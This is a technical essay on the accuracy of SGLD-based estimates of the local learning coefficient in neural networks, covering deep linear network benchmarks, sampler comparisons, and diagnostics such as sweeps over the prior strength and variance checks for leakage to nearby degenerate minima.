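Every mean is too low. Imai's expansion explains most of the MCMC shortfall. It predicts an average of λ − βν, where ν is the singular fluctuation and β is 0.145 at this sample size. With the values of ν that Lau and colleagues estimated from the same samples, it predicts 0.43 for w1², 0.20 for w1² w2⁴ and 0.14 for w1² w2⁶, close to the MCMC column. For the cross, the multiplicity lowers the estimate further.

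SGLD gives a much lower estimate than MCMC for w1² w2⁴. The larger step size reduces the difference, as expected if the chains were too short to explore the flat region around the origin.

The ranking is only partly right. At the smaller step size, SGLD gives an estimate of 0.10 where the true coefficient is 1/4 and also where it is 1/6, and it makes the cross look much more degenerate than w1², although both have coefficient 1/2. The SGLD estimates have standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.18, so a single run could easily reverse the order of the last two rows.

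Lau and colleagues extended the test to coefficients between 0.17 and 1.00 by adding priors that vanish at the origin, and the estimates broadly followed the true values. But in all these models the origin has the lowest coefficient of any minimum, so a chain that starts there cannot move to a more degenerate minimum nearby.

One experiment does compare two points of the same model, (1.0, 0.3) with a coefficient of 1/2 and the origin with a coefficient of 1/4. It supports the claim in the paper's abstract that the method recovers the correct ordering of degeneracy between regions. However, the points are 1.04 apart and lie on separate components of the set of minima, so a chain has to cross a region of higher loss to move between them. No such barrier separates (0, b) from the origin in w1² w2⁴.

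A barrier of this kind may be low. For instance, the loss (w1 − 1)² (w1² + w2²)⁴ has the coefficients 1/2 and 1/4 at the same two points, and its highest value on the straight line between them is about 0.0095. With 1,000 examples, nβK is only 1.4 at the top of the barrier, and a sampler can cross it fairly easily. With a million examples, nβK is about 690 there, and a sampler almost never crosses. So a correct ordering in such a model could depend on the barrier as much as on γ.

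Lau and colleagues plotted chains with γ = 0.0001, 1 and 10,000 and warned that if γ is too small, the chain can move into a neighbourhood with a different loss and degeneracy.

### Deep linear networks scored against the lowest coefficient

A deep linear network computes a linear function by multiplying its input by several weight matrices in turn, but its set of minima has a complicated shape. Miki Aoyagi (2024) derived the lowest coefficient over this set, called the global learning coefficient, in *Consideration on the learning efficiency of multiple-layered neural networks with linear units*. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this value in networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement, both at known minima of the population loss and at minima reached by ordinary training.

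*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* generates such minima by choosing the number of layers and their widths at random and drawing every weight from a standard normal distribution. With probability 0.5, it then replaces a matrix with one of random rank. The authors expect the coefficient at such a point to be close to the global one but say they do not know this for certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the global value is only a lower bound on the coefficient at the tested point.

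In a network where no matrix has reduced rank, the rank of their product equals the smallest width. Near any minimum, the product can then vary freely within the smooth surface of matrices of that rank, and the loss grows quadratically with its distance from the target. All minima therefore have the same coefficient. The comparison is exact, but no neighbouring point has a lower coefficient that could distort it.

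With reduced ranks, the coefficient can vary between minima for the same target. Take two layers of width 100, where the first matrix is invertible and the second has rank 50. The coefficient at this minimum is 5,000, while the lowest coefficient for the same target is 4,687.5. A chain that drifted to the most degenerate minima would return about 4,687.5, which would count as a perfect result on the benchmark. An accurate estimate of 5,000 would appear 7% too high, which is hard to see on a logarithmic plot covering several orders of magnitude.

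The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the estimator gives estimates of the right scale in very large networks, where earlier methods were impractical. But it does not show whether an estimate is locally accurate or reflects a more degenerate minimum elsewhere.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* also reports a test at points whose coefficients are known only to be equal. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive factor and dividing those of the next by the same factor changes neither the output nor the coefficient. The estimates were constant, up to statistical error, over eight orders of magnitude of the factor, with a preconditioner set by hand to compensate for it. This is a useful check against false differences between minima, but it doesn't test whether the estimates miss real ones.

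### Critical points with different losses

Two further experiments track the coefficient as a network moves between critical points during training. Critical points are parameters where the gradient of the loss is zero, so they include saddle points as well as minima.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that compresses input features into fewer dimensions. According to Lau and colleagues, the training loss in this model falls in steps while the coefficient, both estimated and theoretical, rises in steps. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* describes a deep linear network trained from very small initial weights. The network passes near a series of saddle points, where it computes linear maps of increasing rank. A modified estimate of the coefficient rose each time the loss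 fell.

In both cases the stages differ in loss, so the loss would fall if a chain dropped from one stage to the next. A move along one set of minima would not show up in the loss. These experiments are therefore evidence that the estimator tracks large changes during training, but they provide little evidence about whether it can tell apart nearby points on one set of minima.

### Exact values at special and generic points

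Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark is the only one discussed here with exact local learning coefficients at minima of different degeneracy in the same kind of network. It relies on *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024), in which Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi describe the set of minima in terms of ranks.

Suppose a network has N matrices, W1 to WN, all of size d × d, and the target matrix has rank r. The rank pattern of a minimum is the list of the ranks of every matrix and every product of consecutive matrices. Two minima with the same rank pattern have the same local learning coefficient, because an invertible change of basis in the layers turns one into the other.

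In a deep linear network, the set of minima consists of several intersecting branches. The local learning coefficient at a minimum is half the smallest codimension among the branches through it, where a branch's codimension is the number of parameters minus the branch's dimension. A minimum where a larger branch meets a smaller one is therefore more degenerate than nearby minima that lie only on the smaller branch.

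Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in other models half the codimension is only an upper bound on the local coefficient. For the loss w1² w2⁴, the line w2 = 0 has codimension 1, but its coefficient is 1/4 rather than 1/2 because the loss rises as the fourth power of distance from the line. Deep linear networks do not contain whole branches of this flatter kind, so a sampler could pass the benchmark and still do badly near such a branch in another model.

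The benchmark uses two kinds of minima:

- At a *special* point, every matrix and every product of consecutive matrices has the lowest possible rank, r. Many branches meet there, and the coefficient equals the global one, which Aoyagi's formula gives. Hitchcock and Hoogland draw r between 0 and d/2.
- At a *generic* point, each matrix has its own random rank between 1 and d, with its rows and columns shuffled. The coefficient comes from a search over the branches through that point. Such points can be special by chance but are less degenerate on average.

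In both cases, the construction starts from matrices of zeros and ones and applies a random change of basis. The search over branches soon requires too much computation, so the generic networks have only 2 to 5 layers, widths of 5 to 50 and at most about 10,000 parameters. Tests that use only special points go up to 100 million parameters.

For each setting, Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 learning problems and ran one chain of 50,000 steps on each, discarding the first 90% of the steps. They used a data set of a million examples, batches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n. Because they ran one chain per problem, the spread of their results combines differences between networks with randomness in the chain. It does not show how much estimates vary across repeated chains at a single minimum, which is needed to decide whether two nearby points differ.

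### Results for five samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested plain SGLD and four other samplers. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and an Adam-like variant both adapt each parameter's step size, and the Adam-like variant also uses a running average of the gradient. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum, and SGNHT also adjusts the friction automatically.

At special points in the 10-million-parameter class, every sampler had some step size at which the mean error was close to zero. For plain SGLD, a substantial fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less for a given mean error. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters and less clear at 100,000.

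The comparison of special and generic points in the small networks bears more directly on neighbours:

| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | too low, more scatter | accurate |
| RMSProp variant | little or no overestimation, more scatter | systematically too high |
| Adam variant | little or no overestimation, more scatter | systematically too high |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | similar accuracy, more scatter | accurate, less scatter |

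Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size that gave each sampler the best average accuracy. They tuned it separately for special and generic points, but both tunings gave the same step size for every sampler except SGHMC. This is a fair way to compare samplers, but it requires knowing the true coefficients. Without them, a step size chosen from the loss trace may give less accurate estimates.

The tuning can also hide errors that cancel. Even when the average error is near zero, large steps may be raising the estimates while an unexplored flat region or a more degenerate point nearby lowers them.

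### Why these errors do not come from neighbours

SGLD's estimates are too low at the more degenerate points. At a special point, this cannot be because the chains drift to minima with lower coefficients, since no point in the set has a lower coefficient.

Incomplete exploration is a more plausible cause. Consider a special point that the benchmark's rules allow, with five layers of width 10, a target of zero and all weights equal to zero. Its coefficient is 30. If noise alone moved the weights, each would have a variance of v = ηT after T steps, and the expected excess loss would be

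10⁶ v⁵.

With η = 10⁻⁷ and T = 50,000, v is 0.005, and the loss has barely affected the chain. Multiplying the expected loss by nβ gives 0.23, less than a hundredth of the true coefficient.

This result is very sensitive to the step size because the loss is a tenth-degree polynomial near zero. A step size five times as large would multiply the expected loss by 3,125, which could easily be enough for the chain to reach the region where the loss confines it. However, Hitchcock and Hoogland report that larger steps did not improve SGLD much at special points and caused more numerical failures. A single step size has to suit both the flat and the steep directions, and networks of different depths need different values. Short chains may explain part of the underestimation, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

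This kind of leakage also doesn't explain why the RMSProp and Adam variants overestimate the coefficient. At a generic point, minima with lower coefficients do exist elsewhere in the set, but a chain that reached them would return a lower estimate. Discretization error and minibatch noise both push estimates upward, so they are possible causes, but Hitchcock and Hoogland say they have no explanation.

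The accuracy of plain SGLD at generic points is the most encouraging result for comparing minima. If the sampler had moved all the way to the most degenerate minima, some estimates could have been considerably lower. For example, in a two-layer network of width 50 with a target of zero, the coefficient is 1,250 at a minimum where the second matrix is zero and the first is invertible. At the most degenerate minima it is 937.5, which is 25% lower.

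A partial move would be much harder to detect. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. If just one singular value of the first matrix fell to zero, the coefficient would drop by 2%, from 1,250 to 1,225.5. A systematic upward error of the same size would cancel this drop.

### Scoring the order of estimates

Hitchcock and Hoogland also report an order preservation rate, since the order of two coefficients often matters more than their values. They take all pairs of estimates in a class of networks and count how often the point with the lower true coefficient also has the lower estimate. With 100 problems there are up to 4,950 pairs.

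The RMSProp and Adam variants preserved order over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, at least in the larger networks. Samplers also ordered the estimates well at step sizes too small for good accuracy, possibly because short chains lower all estimates by roughly similar factors. A sampler with a large systematic error may therefore be good enough for comparing different networks.

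But the pairs in this score come from different networks, and their coefficients vary widely. In the 10-million-parameter class, networks have 2 to 20 layers and widths from 500 to 2,000. By Aoyagi's formula, the coefficient at a special point can range from about 66,000 to about 1.9 million. An estimator with an error of 10%, or even a crude guess based on width alone, would still order most such pairs correctly.

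Two nearby points in one network share their architecture, their target and most of their geometry. If they differ in only one singular value, their coefficients may differ by a tiny fraction. Errors that depend on the architecture would mostly cancel when the two estimates are compared, but leakage would not, because it affects only the less degenerate point. A high rate of order preservation across networks therefore does not carry over to nearby points in the same network.

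### How far apart the benchmark keeps its minima

The benchmark's exact coefficients could be used to test close pairs of points, but the random change of basis keeps generic points away from more degenerate ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland build each basis change from two random rotations and a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries between e^(−1/2) and e^(1/2), or about 0.61 and 1.65. They chose this narrow range to keep the weights numerically well behaved.

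A layer's final matrix is a matrix of zeros and ones with one basis change on its left and the inverse of another on its right. Each can shrink a nonzero singular value by a factor of at most e^(−1/2). Every nonzero singular value of the final matrix is therefore at least

e^(−1/2) · e^(−1/2) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37.

Reducing a matrix's rank requires changing it by at least its smallest nonzero singular value, so no layer can lose rank without a change of at least 0.37.

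This limits how close a more degenerate minimum can be. The formula for the coefficient implies that a minimum can have a lower coefficient than the starting point only if some matrix, or some product of consecutive matrices, has a lower rank there. In a two-layer network, the target fixes the rank of the full product, so one of the two matrices must lose rank, and the distance is at least 0.37. In deeper networks, a product of two neighbouring matrices can also lose rank when the directions that one matrix outputs rotate into directions that the next maps to zero, which may take a shorter move. But the basis changes between the layers cancel in the product, so its nonzero singular values are also at least 0.37 and the move cannot be arbitrarily short.

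Noise alone moves a chain 0.07 in a flat direction over 50,000 steps at η = 10⁻⁷, which is well short of 0.37, but drift may have carried some chains farther from their starting points. Because the distance is 0.37, the benchmark does not test cases where a less degenerate minimum lies 0.1 or 0.01 from a more degenerate one.

### A close pair that would test resolution

A two-layer network with 2 × 2 matrices is enough to fill this gap. Set the target to zero and start at

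W2 = 0, W1 = diag(1, s),

where diag(1, s) is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and s, and s lies between 0 and 1. If the inputs are independent with unit variance, the excess loss K is the sum of the squared entries of the product W2 W1. It is zero at this point for every s.

For s > 0, W1 is invertible, so the product is zero near the starting point only if all four entries of W2 are zero. The minima there form a branch of codimension 4, and the loss rises quadratically away from it, so λ = 4/2 = 2.

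At s = 0 the starting point also lies on a second branch, where W1 has rank one and W2 maps the image of W1 to zero. These requirements impose one and two conditions respectively, so the codimension is 3 and λ = 3/2.

The lower-rank matrix nearest to diag(1, s) is diag(1, 0), so the nearest more degenerate minimum is exactly s away, and the loss is zero along the straight path between the two points. An experimenter can make this distance as small as desired by reducing s, without changing either coefficient, which the benchmark's random construction does not allow.

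We can calculate what exact sampling would return. Write t for nβ again, and let σ1 and σ2 be the singular values of a sampled W1. Once W1 is fixed, the four entries of W2 are Gaussian in suitable coordinates. Two of them have stiffness 2tσ1² + γ and the other two have stiffness 2tσ2² + γ. Averaging the loss over W2 gives

λ̂ = E[2tσ1²/(2tσ1² + γ) + 2tσ2²/(2tσ2² + γ)],

where E averages over the sampled values of W1. Each fraction is at most 1, so the estimate cannot exceed 2. Near the starting point, σ1 is close to 1 and its fraction is nearly 1 unless γ is very large. The result therefore depends on σ2. If the samples of W1 gather around rank one, the second fraction averages 1/2 and the estimate is 3/2.

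When the prior is narrow enough to keep σ1 near 1, the weight of the region around rank one, relative to the region around the starting point, is about

√(πnβ) s² exp(−γs²/2).

With n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n, the square root is about 477. At s = 0.5, γ must be about 75 to reduce the ratio to 0.01. With the benchmark's γ of 1, exact sampling at s = 0.5 would give about 1.5, which is the value for s = 0.

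The next table gives the highest estimate that any γ can produce at this sample size.

| s | Best γ | Estimate (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 250 | 1.97 |
| 0.2 | about 430 | 1.88 |
| 0.15 | about 530 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | about 600 | 1.53 |

The best estimate is halfway between the two coefficients at s ≈ 0.15. Rescaling σ2 by s shows that the accuracy depends on nβs⁴, so getting the same accuracy at a tenth of the distance requires an nβ 10,000 times larger. The required nβ grows more slowly than under the sixth-power law for w1² w2⁴ because the loss is only quadratic in the vanishing singular value.

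A γ that works at s > 0 still distorts the estimate at s = 0. With γ = 250, the estimates are 1.97 at s = 0.3 and 1.30 at s = 0. They are in the right order, but they differ by 0.67 instead of the correct 0.5.

To test SGLD itself, one would start several independent chains at each of several values of s, such as 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, with identical settings. Every point except s = 0 has coefficient 2, so any fall in the estimates as s shrinks towards zero is an error, and the value of s where it occurs gives the resolution. The repeated chains would also give a standard error, which the one-chain design does not.

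By the same approximation as for w1² w2⁴, with η = 10⁻⁷, fewer than 1% of chains of 50,000 steps, the benchmark's length, would reach rank one from s = 0.24 or farther. More than half would reach it from s = 0.1, although the approximation is rough that close. Plain SGLD with γ = 1 should therefore return about 2 at s = 0.3, where exact sampling would return about 1.5, because nearly all chains would end before reaching rank one. With longer chains from the same point, the estimate should eventually fall toward 1.5.

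Hitchcock and Hoogland's generator rejects generic points with a target of zero, but adding one unit to every layer and connecting the new units with a weight of 1 in both matrices makes the pair compatible with it. The target then has rank one, the coefficients become 4.5 and 4, and the distance is still s.

The same design works at any width d. The coefficient is d²/2 when W2 = 0 and W1 is invertible, and it falls by (d − 1)/2 when one singular value of W1 reaches zero. At d = 1,000, it drops from 500,000 to 499,500.5, or by 0.1%. The relative errors that Hitchcock and Hoogland plot would be unsuitable for scoring such a pair, because an error of 1% is ten times the difference to be detected.

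Even without bias, nβK varies between samples by about √λ, or 707, so measuring a difference of 499.5 precisely takes many independent samples. The small version is therefore the better one to run first, because the difference there is a quarter of the larger coefficient and an estimate that falls to 1.5 too early is easy to recognize.

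## Comparing points within one trained network

The true coefficients of trained nonlinear networks are not known, so researchers run the same sampler with the same settings at several points and interpret the differences between the estimates. A difference may come partly from the coefficients and partly from curvature, slope or mixing speed, which vary between points even when the settings do not. The numbers below for example losses are again calculations.

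### Image classifiers

Lau and colleagues used the same γ, nβ, step size and chain length for all the ResNet18 classifiers in a set, such as those trained with different learning rates. Subtracting one estimate from another therefore cancels any error that depends only on these settings.

An error that depends on curvature does not cancel when points are compared. With 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, the chains restrict movement in weakly curved directions roughly as much as a prior of strength γ = 1,700 would, although γ was set to 1. A flatter network would therefore get a lower estimate even if its coefficient were the same. Learning rate affects curvature because gradient descent with learning rate α cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/α. So part of the drop in the estimates at high learning rates could come from flatter endpoints. Longer chains would help to separate this effect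 from a real difference in coefficients, because only a gap caused by unfinished equilibration should shrink.

The manual removal of negative and divergent estimates can distort comparisons between points because failures are more common at some points than at others. Chains diverge most easily at the sharpest points, and estimates go negative most easily where the loss can still fall. Suppose the estimates at one checkpoint are normally distributed with a mean one standard deviation above zero. Deleting the negative ones raises their average by 0.29 standard deviations, while a checkpoint with only positive estimates is unaffected. A comparison should therefore report how many runs failed at each point.

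### Attention heads

Wang and colleagues compare parts of a network using a weight-refined coefficient, which varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. They project each SGLD step onto that component's weights. This reduces the dimension and rules out any nearby point that the chain could reach only by changing other weights.

The estimates for two heads at one checkpoint come from varying different weights around the same point, so a difference between them gives no information about neighbouring minima. The estimates for one head at two checkpoints are taken at different points, but the frozen weights have also changed.

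With γ = 200 and nβ = 30, the prior halves the contribution of any direction with a curvature of 6.7, so the ranking of heads could partly be a ranking by sharpness. Some evidence suggests that it reflects more than sharpness. Wang and colleagues clustered the heads by how the estimates changed during training, and the clusters matched their separate classification of the heads by function. In the second layer, heads with higher estimates tended to memorize more multigrams (common token sequences, possibly with gaps). These results make the estimates useful for describing heads, but they do not test whether a chain stayed near its starting point.

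They also changed the data while keeping the weights fixed. Two induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, had nearly identical estimates on the training data, but one had a clearly higher estimate on computer code. Here the starting point and the settings are the same, so distance to a degenerate neighbour in weight space cannot explain the gap by itself. However, weights trained on general text need not minimize the loss on code. If the loss has a gradient g at the starting point, an equilibrated sampler moves downhill, which lowers the estimate by about

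(nβ)² |g|² / γ,

or 4.5 |g|² with these settings. The two heads may have different gradients on code, and this would also separate their estimates.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to check whether a point is a local minimum, and that a point reached during training is unlikely to be one.

Hitchcock and Hoogland used the same weight-refined estimate to compare samplers on an attention head of a four-layer transformer. The true coefficients were not known, so they judged the samplers by stability. Plain SGLD did not give consistent curves over training, but SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning did, with fewer spikes in the loss.

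Changing step sizes could explain this. A step size that suits a flat checkpoint may be too large for a sharp one, and RMSProp adjusts the step size to the gradients. This makes checkpoints easier to compare, but chains with the same nominal step size no longer travel the same distance. Smooth curves are also compatible with a constant bias, and the same sampler overestimated the coefficient at generic points of the deep linear benchmark. A chain that drifted to a more degenerate neighbour at every checkpoint could also produce a smooth curve.

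The local learning coefficient at a minimum cannot exceed half the number of parameters that the sampler varies, so an estimate above that limit must be wrong even if the true coefficient is unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that RMSProp estimates jumped far above this limit once the step size was too large, whereas an Adam-like sampler deteriorated gradually, with no obvious sign of the problem in its loss traces.

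### Policies in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The return is 1 if the mouse reaches the cheese, discounted for each step it takes, and 0 if it runs out of time. In place of the loss, they used regret, the gap between the policy's expected return and the best possible one. Training passes through phases in which the policy stays roughly the same.

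They estimated the coefficient in 25 independently trained networks, at six checkpoints in each phase. They used a preconditioned sampler with γ = 200, nβ = 1,000, a step size of 10⁻⁶ and five chains of 6,000 steps. The last column of the table gives the average rise in regret during sampling, which is their mean estimate divided by nβ.

| Phase | Policy | Mean estimate (standard deviation) | Implied rise in regret |
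|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up or left with equal probability | 28 (6) | 0.03 |
| 2 | To the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 (47) | 0.13 |
| 3 | Straight to the cheese | 329 (85) | 0.33 |

The gaps between phases are large, and the settings are the same throughout. But the phases also differ in regret, so the points being compared do not all lie in one set of minima. The last column suggests that the samples were not very local. Since the return never exceeds 1, a rise of 0.33 means the policies sampled around phase 3 lost about a third of the highest conceivable return. Many of them were presumably no longer phase 3 policies.

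Elliott and colleagues wanted chains long enough for the mean regret to converge, but their settings also had to avoid three problems. With a weak prior, a large nβ and a small step size, the sampler improves the policy and in effect continues training. With a weak prior, a small nβ and a large step size, it spends most of its time at policies about as bad as a generic one. With a strong prior and a small nβ, the regret stays so close to its starting value that the difference is mostly noise.

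A change within phase 3 is more relevant to neighbouring minima. In every run, the estimate gradually fell while the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training settling on simpler representations of the same policy. That would be a real difference between points with nearly the same performance, but the SGLD settings could also produce such a fall. The network converts its outputs to probabilities with a softmax, which never gives any move a probability of exactly zero, so finite weights can approach the optimal policy but never reach it. As the probabilities move closer to 0 and 1, the same change in the outputs affects the regret less, so the regret around the weights flattens. With γ fixed at 200, the estimate could then fall even if the local learning coefficient stayed the same. Repeating the estimates at late checkpoints with several values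 of γ and nβ would help to distinguish these explanations.

Elliott and colleagues say that the estimate makes sense as an approximation to the true coefficient near any local minimum of the regret. Their theorem also covers local minima that are not global if the variance of the regret estimates meets a condition, which they say needs checking at such points. They do not extend this interpretation to points that are not minima. At their settings, the gradient formula implies that a gradient g would lower an equilibrated estimate by 5,000 |g|². A gradient of length 0.1 would therefore lower it by 50, which is more than the mean estimate in phase 1. The phase 1 estimates were positive and similar across networks, which suggests that the gradients there were small or at least similar.

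### The effect of dimension

A large network can have neighbouring minima whose coefficients differ by much more than 1/4 or 1/2. The prior excludes a neighbour at distance r only if γr²/2 exceeds Δλ log(nβ) plus a constant. If Δλ = 100, nβ = 72,000 and the constant is zero, γr² must exceed about 2,200, compared with 22 for Δλ = 1. At r = 0.3, this requires γ to be about 25,000, and the prior then removes more than half the contribution of every direction with curvature below 0.35.

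A large Δλ requires a stronger prior when a single short move frees many directions at once. If the chain can reach the neighbour only through many separate changes, each of which frees a few directions, then r² grows in proportion to Δλ and the required γ stays the same.

A linear neuron provides an example. Give it D incoming weights u and one outgoing weight w, and let the correct output be zero. With independent inputs of unit variance, the excess loss is

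K = (u1² + … + uD²) w².

At u = 0 and w = s, the coefficient is D/2. At w = 0 the incoming weights no longer matter, and the coefficient is 1/2. With D = 201, the coefficient falls from 100.5 to 0.5 over a distance of s. The next table gives the estimate from exact sampling at s = 1 and nβ = 72,000.

| γ | Estimate (true value 100.5) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 900 | 14 |
| 1,100 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 94 |

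The estimate jumps at γ ≈ 980, less than half of the 2,200 from the simple formula, so the constant we set to zero matters. Across the jump, the starting region's share of the probability rises from 10% to 90% while γ changes by only about 1%, so almost any practical sweep would miss the intermediate values.

Higher dimension also speeds up the drift. With γ = 1 and η = 10⁻⁷, the chain reaches w = 0 after an average of s²/((D − 1)η) steps, or 50,000 at s = 1. The prior can hold the chain near its starting point only if its pull on w balances the drift somewhere between 0 and s, which requires γs² to be at least 4D, or about 800 here.

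Sampling noise can also hide a gap of 100 between two coefficients. If both are around 100,000, each point needs about 500 independent samples for the gap to equal five standard errors.

### Should the estimate return the strict local value?

If a chain started at (0, b) on the loss w1² w2⁴ returns 1/4, whether that is an error depends on what the estimate is supposed to measure.

Hitchcock and Hoogland hold that a good local sampler should reproduce the exact local coefficient, meaning the correct volume-scaling rate at the point itself. Elliott and colleagues likewise define the coefficient at a point as the limit over ever smaller balls. On this view, leakage from the origin is an error. The exact value is useful because it does not depend on the sampler or on smooth changes of coordinates, and because researchers can check an estimator against it wherever mathematicians have computed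 it.

Cai treats measurements taken during training as properties of a finite scale. The width of the prior is then "part of what the finite probe measures", and Cai reserves λ for the limit of large nβ at a true minimum. The main reason is that a mid-training checkpoint may not be a minimum, and the volume law does not define a coefficient for it if it isn't.

Trained minima provide another argument for the finite-scale view. Training rarely ends exactly on a more degenerate set, so most trained points on one smooth branch would have the same strict coefficient, even if some lay within 0.001 of a more degenerate point. At a loss scale of 1/(nβ), those nearby points behave like the more degenerate one. For w1² w2⁴ with n = 10⁶, no γ gives an estimate above 1/4 at b = 0.2, so it may be more informative to call that point degenerate at this scale than to insist on its strict coefficient of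 1/2.

Elliott and colleagues' theory gives some support to this regional reading, although their definition of the coefficient is strict. They predict which policies a Bayesian learner prefers by comparing the posterior weights of whole neighbourhoods. If a neighbourhood contains a more degenerate minimum with the same regret, the comparison should include it.

Finite-scale values mean little unless γ, nβ and the parameterization are also reported. Even then, not every number a chain produces is a valid finite-scale estimate. If a chain stops partway between two regions, its average depends on the step size and on when the run ended, so it describes neither the strict coefficient nor the localized posterior.

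The strict value is the right target for deciding whether one minimum is more degenerate than another. A finite-scale value is better for measuring how much freedom the weights have within a certain distance and loss increase. Wang and colleagues mostly need only the order of the estimates to match the order of the true coefficients, but leakage can prevent even this for nearby points.

### Sweeps over γ and chain length

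A single pair of estimates cannot show whether the settings caused the gap between them. Sweeping γ at both points can be much more informative, provided the chains are long enough for the prior to take effect. If the estimate at a point has two plateaus as γ varies, the one at higher γ is the better candidate for the local value. In the neuron example, the estimate is about 0.5 at small γ and close to 100 at γ between 1,100 and a few thousand. The plateau at small γ is just as flat, so flatness alone does not identify the right one.

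A sweep over chain length, with γ and η fixed, shows whether the estimate has settled. Running both sweeps at both points is best, since the estimates at neighbouring points can plateau at different settings.

Using the same random numbers throughout a sweep makes small changes easier to detect. Cai does this for the minibatches and injected noise, so chains with different prior widths share much of their randomness. Independent repeats are still needed to measure the remaining uncertainty.

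### A second chain at the suspected neighbour

Another check starts with a candidate for the more degenerate minimum. One way to find a candidate is to run gradient descent from the last sample of a long chain until the loss returns to its baseline, but this may only find another ordinary point close to the degenerate set. It can be better to build the candidate directly, for example by setting an almost unused neuron's outgoing weights to zero and checking that the loss does not rise.

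The first test is to start a second chain at the candidate but keep the prior centred on the original point. Both chains then have the same target distribution, so they must agree if they run long enough. For w1² w2⁴ with n = 10⁶, γ = 1, η = 10⁻⁷, 50,000 steps and the prior centred on (0, 1), a chain from (0, 1) gives about 0.50, while one from the origin gives about 0.02. The first chain therefore stays near (0, 1) because it is too short, not because the prior keeps it there.

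The second test also moves the prior to the candidate and estimates the candidate's own coefficient. If that estimate is stable and low, and both chains in the first test settled near the same value, the original estimate probably reflects the neighbour. If the chains in the first test agreed on a higher value, the prior probably kept them away from the neighbour.

### Comparing the variance with the mean

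The samples contain further information in the spread of nβL. Suppose that one region dominates and has multiplicity 1. At large nβ, the quantity nβK then follows a gamma distribution whose mean and variance are both λ. If a chain spends a fraction p of its time in one region and 1 − p in another, the variance exceeds the mean by

p(1 − p)Δλ².

Excess variance may therefore mean that the chain has sampled from two regions. With Δλ = 100 and p = 1/2, the excess is 2,500. The excess appears only if the chain visits both regions after burn-in, so a chain that has moved entirely to the neighbouring region shows none. In high dimension, a stationary chain divides its time evenly between the regions only at very specific settings.

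When Δλ is small, the variance is only slightly larger than the mean. At (0, 1) on w1² w2⁴, with γ = 5 and n = 10⁶, the mean is 0.314 and the variance is 0.323. Detecting this difference would take roughly 100,000 independent samples, and a chain with η = 10⁻⁷ needs millions of steps to move between the regions even once.

The test is better at detecting a prior that is too strong. At γ = 10⁵ the mean is again about 0.30, but the variance is only 0.17. To see why, start from the derivatives of the free energy that Cai uses, in which the first derivative gives the mean loss and the second gives minus the variance. For exact sampling, it follows that

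variance − mean = −(change in the mean per unit of log(nβ)).

The variance is therefore larger than the mean when a degenerate neighbouring point is starting to dominate, and smaller when the prior still masks curvature. Slope, step size and minibatch noise can also make the two differ. In the next table, σ² is the noise variance of each recorded loss, and s is ηnβh/4 for a direction with curvature h.

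| Cause | Variance minus mean |
|---|---|
| Two regions | p(1 − p)Δλ² |
| Strong prior, one quadratic direction, r = nβh/(nβh + γ) | −r(1 − r)/2 |
| Constant slope g | 2(nβ)²\|g\|²/γ |
| Large steps, one quadratic direction | s/(2(1 − s)²) |
| Minibatch noise in the recorded loss | (nβ)²σ² |

### Removing minibatch noise from the variance

Cai mainly addresses the last row. A variance calculated from minibatch losses includes both the change in loss as the sampler moves and the variation between batches at a fixed point. Once the variance is multiplied by (nβ)², the second part can be far larger than the first. In a test on a quadratic loss with a local learning coefficient of 1/2, the raw variance gave an estimate of 6.83.

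Cai's correction evaluates several fresh batches at each retained sample, uses the spread within each group to measure the batch noise, and subtracts it. In the quadratic test, this reduced the estimate to 0.58, compared with an exact value of 0.55 for the step size used. On average, the correction recovers the noiseless variance of the path the chain took, whether or not the chain has converged. The batches must be separate from those used for SGLD's updates, so the usual shortcut of reusing SGLD's minibatch losses does not work.

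The correction also does not remove the effect of the slope. For a purely linear loss with gradient g, Cai shows that the ordinary estimate is −(nβ)²|g|²/γ and the variance is (nβ)²|g|²/γ. A point can therefore have excess variance without a degenerate neighbour, just because it is not a minimum.

Both problems appeared when Cai trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits and ran five chains at each checkpoint, with nβ = 10,000.

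| Epoch | Ordinary estimate | Raw variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

The negative estimate after the first epoch means that the sampler found points with lower loss than the checkpoint. Between epochs 40 and 100, the raw variance fell and the corrected variance rose in all five networks, so the two measures rank these checkpoints in opposite orders. Batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40 and 59.2% at epoch 100.

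At epochs 40 and 100 the corrected variance is below the ordinary estimate, the pattern that a strong prior produces. Two other observations point the same way. The samples' typical displacement was within about 1% of the prior width at the checkpoints where Cai varied that width, so the loss confined only a small share of the directions. And the corrected variance rose steeply at epochs 40 and 100 when the prior became wider:

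| Relative prior width | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 |
| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 |

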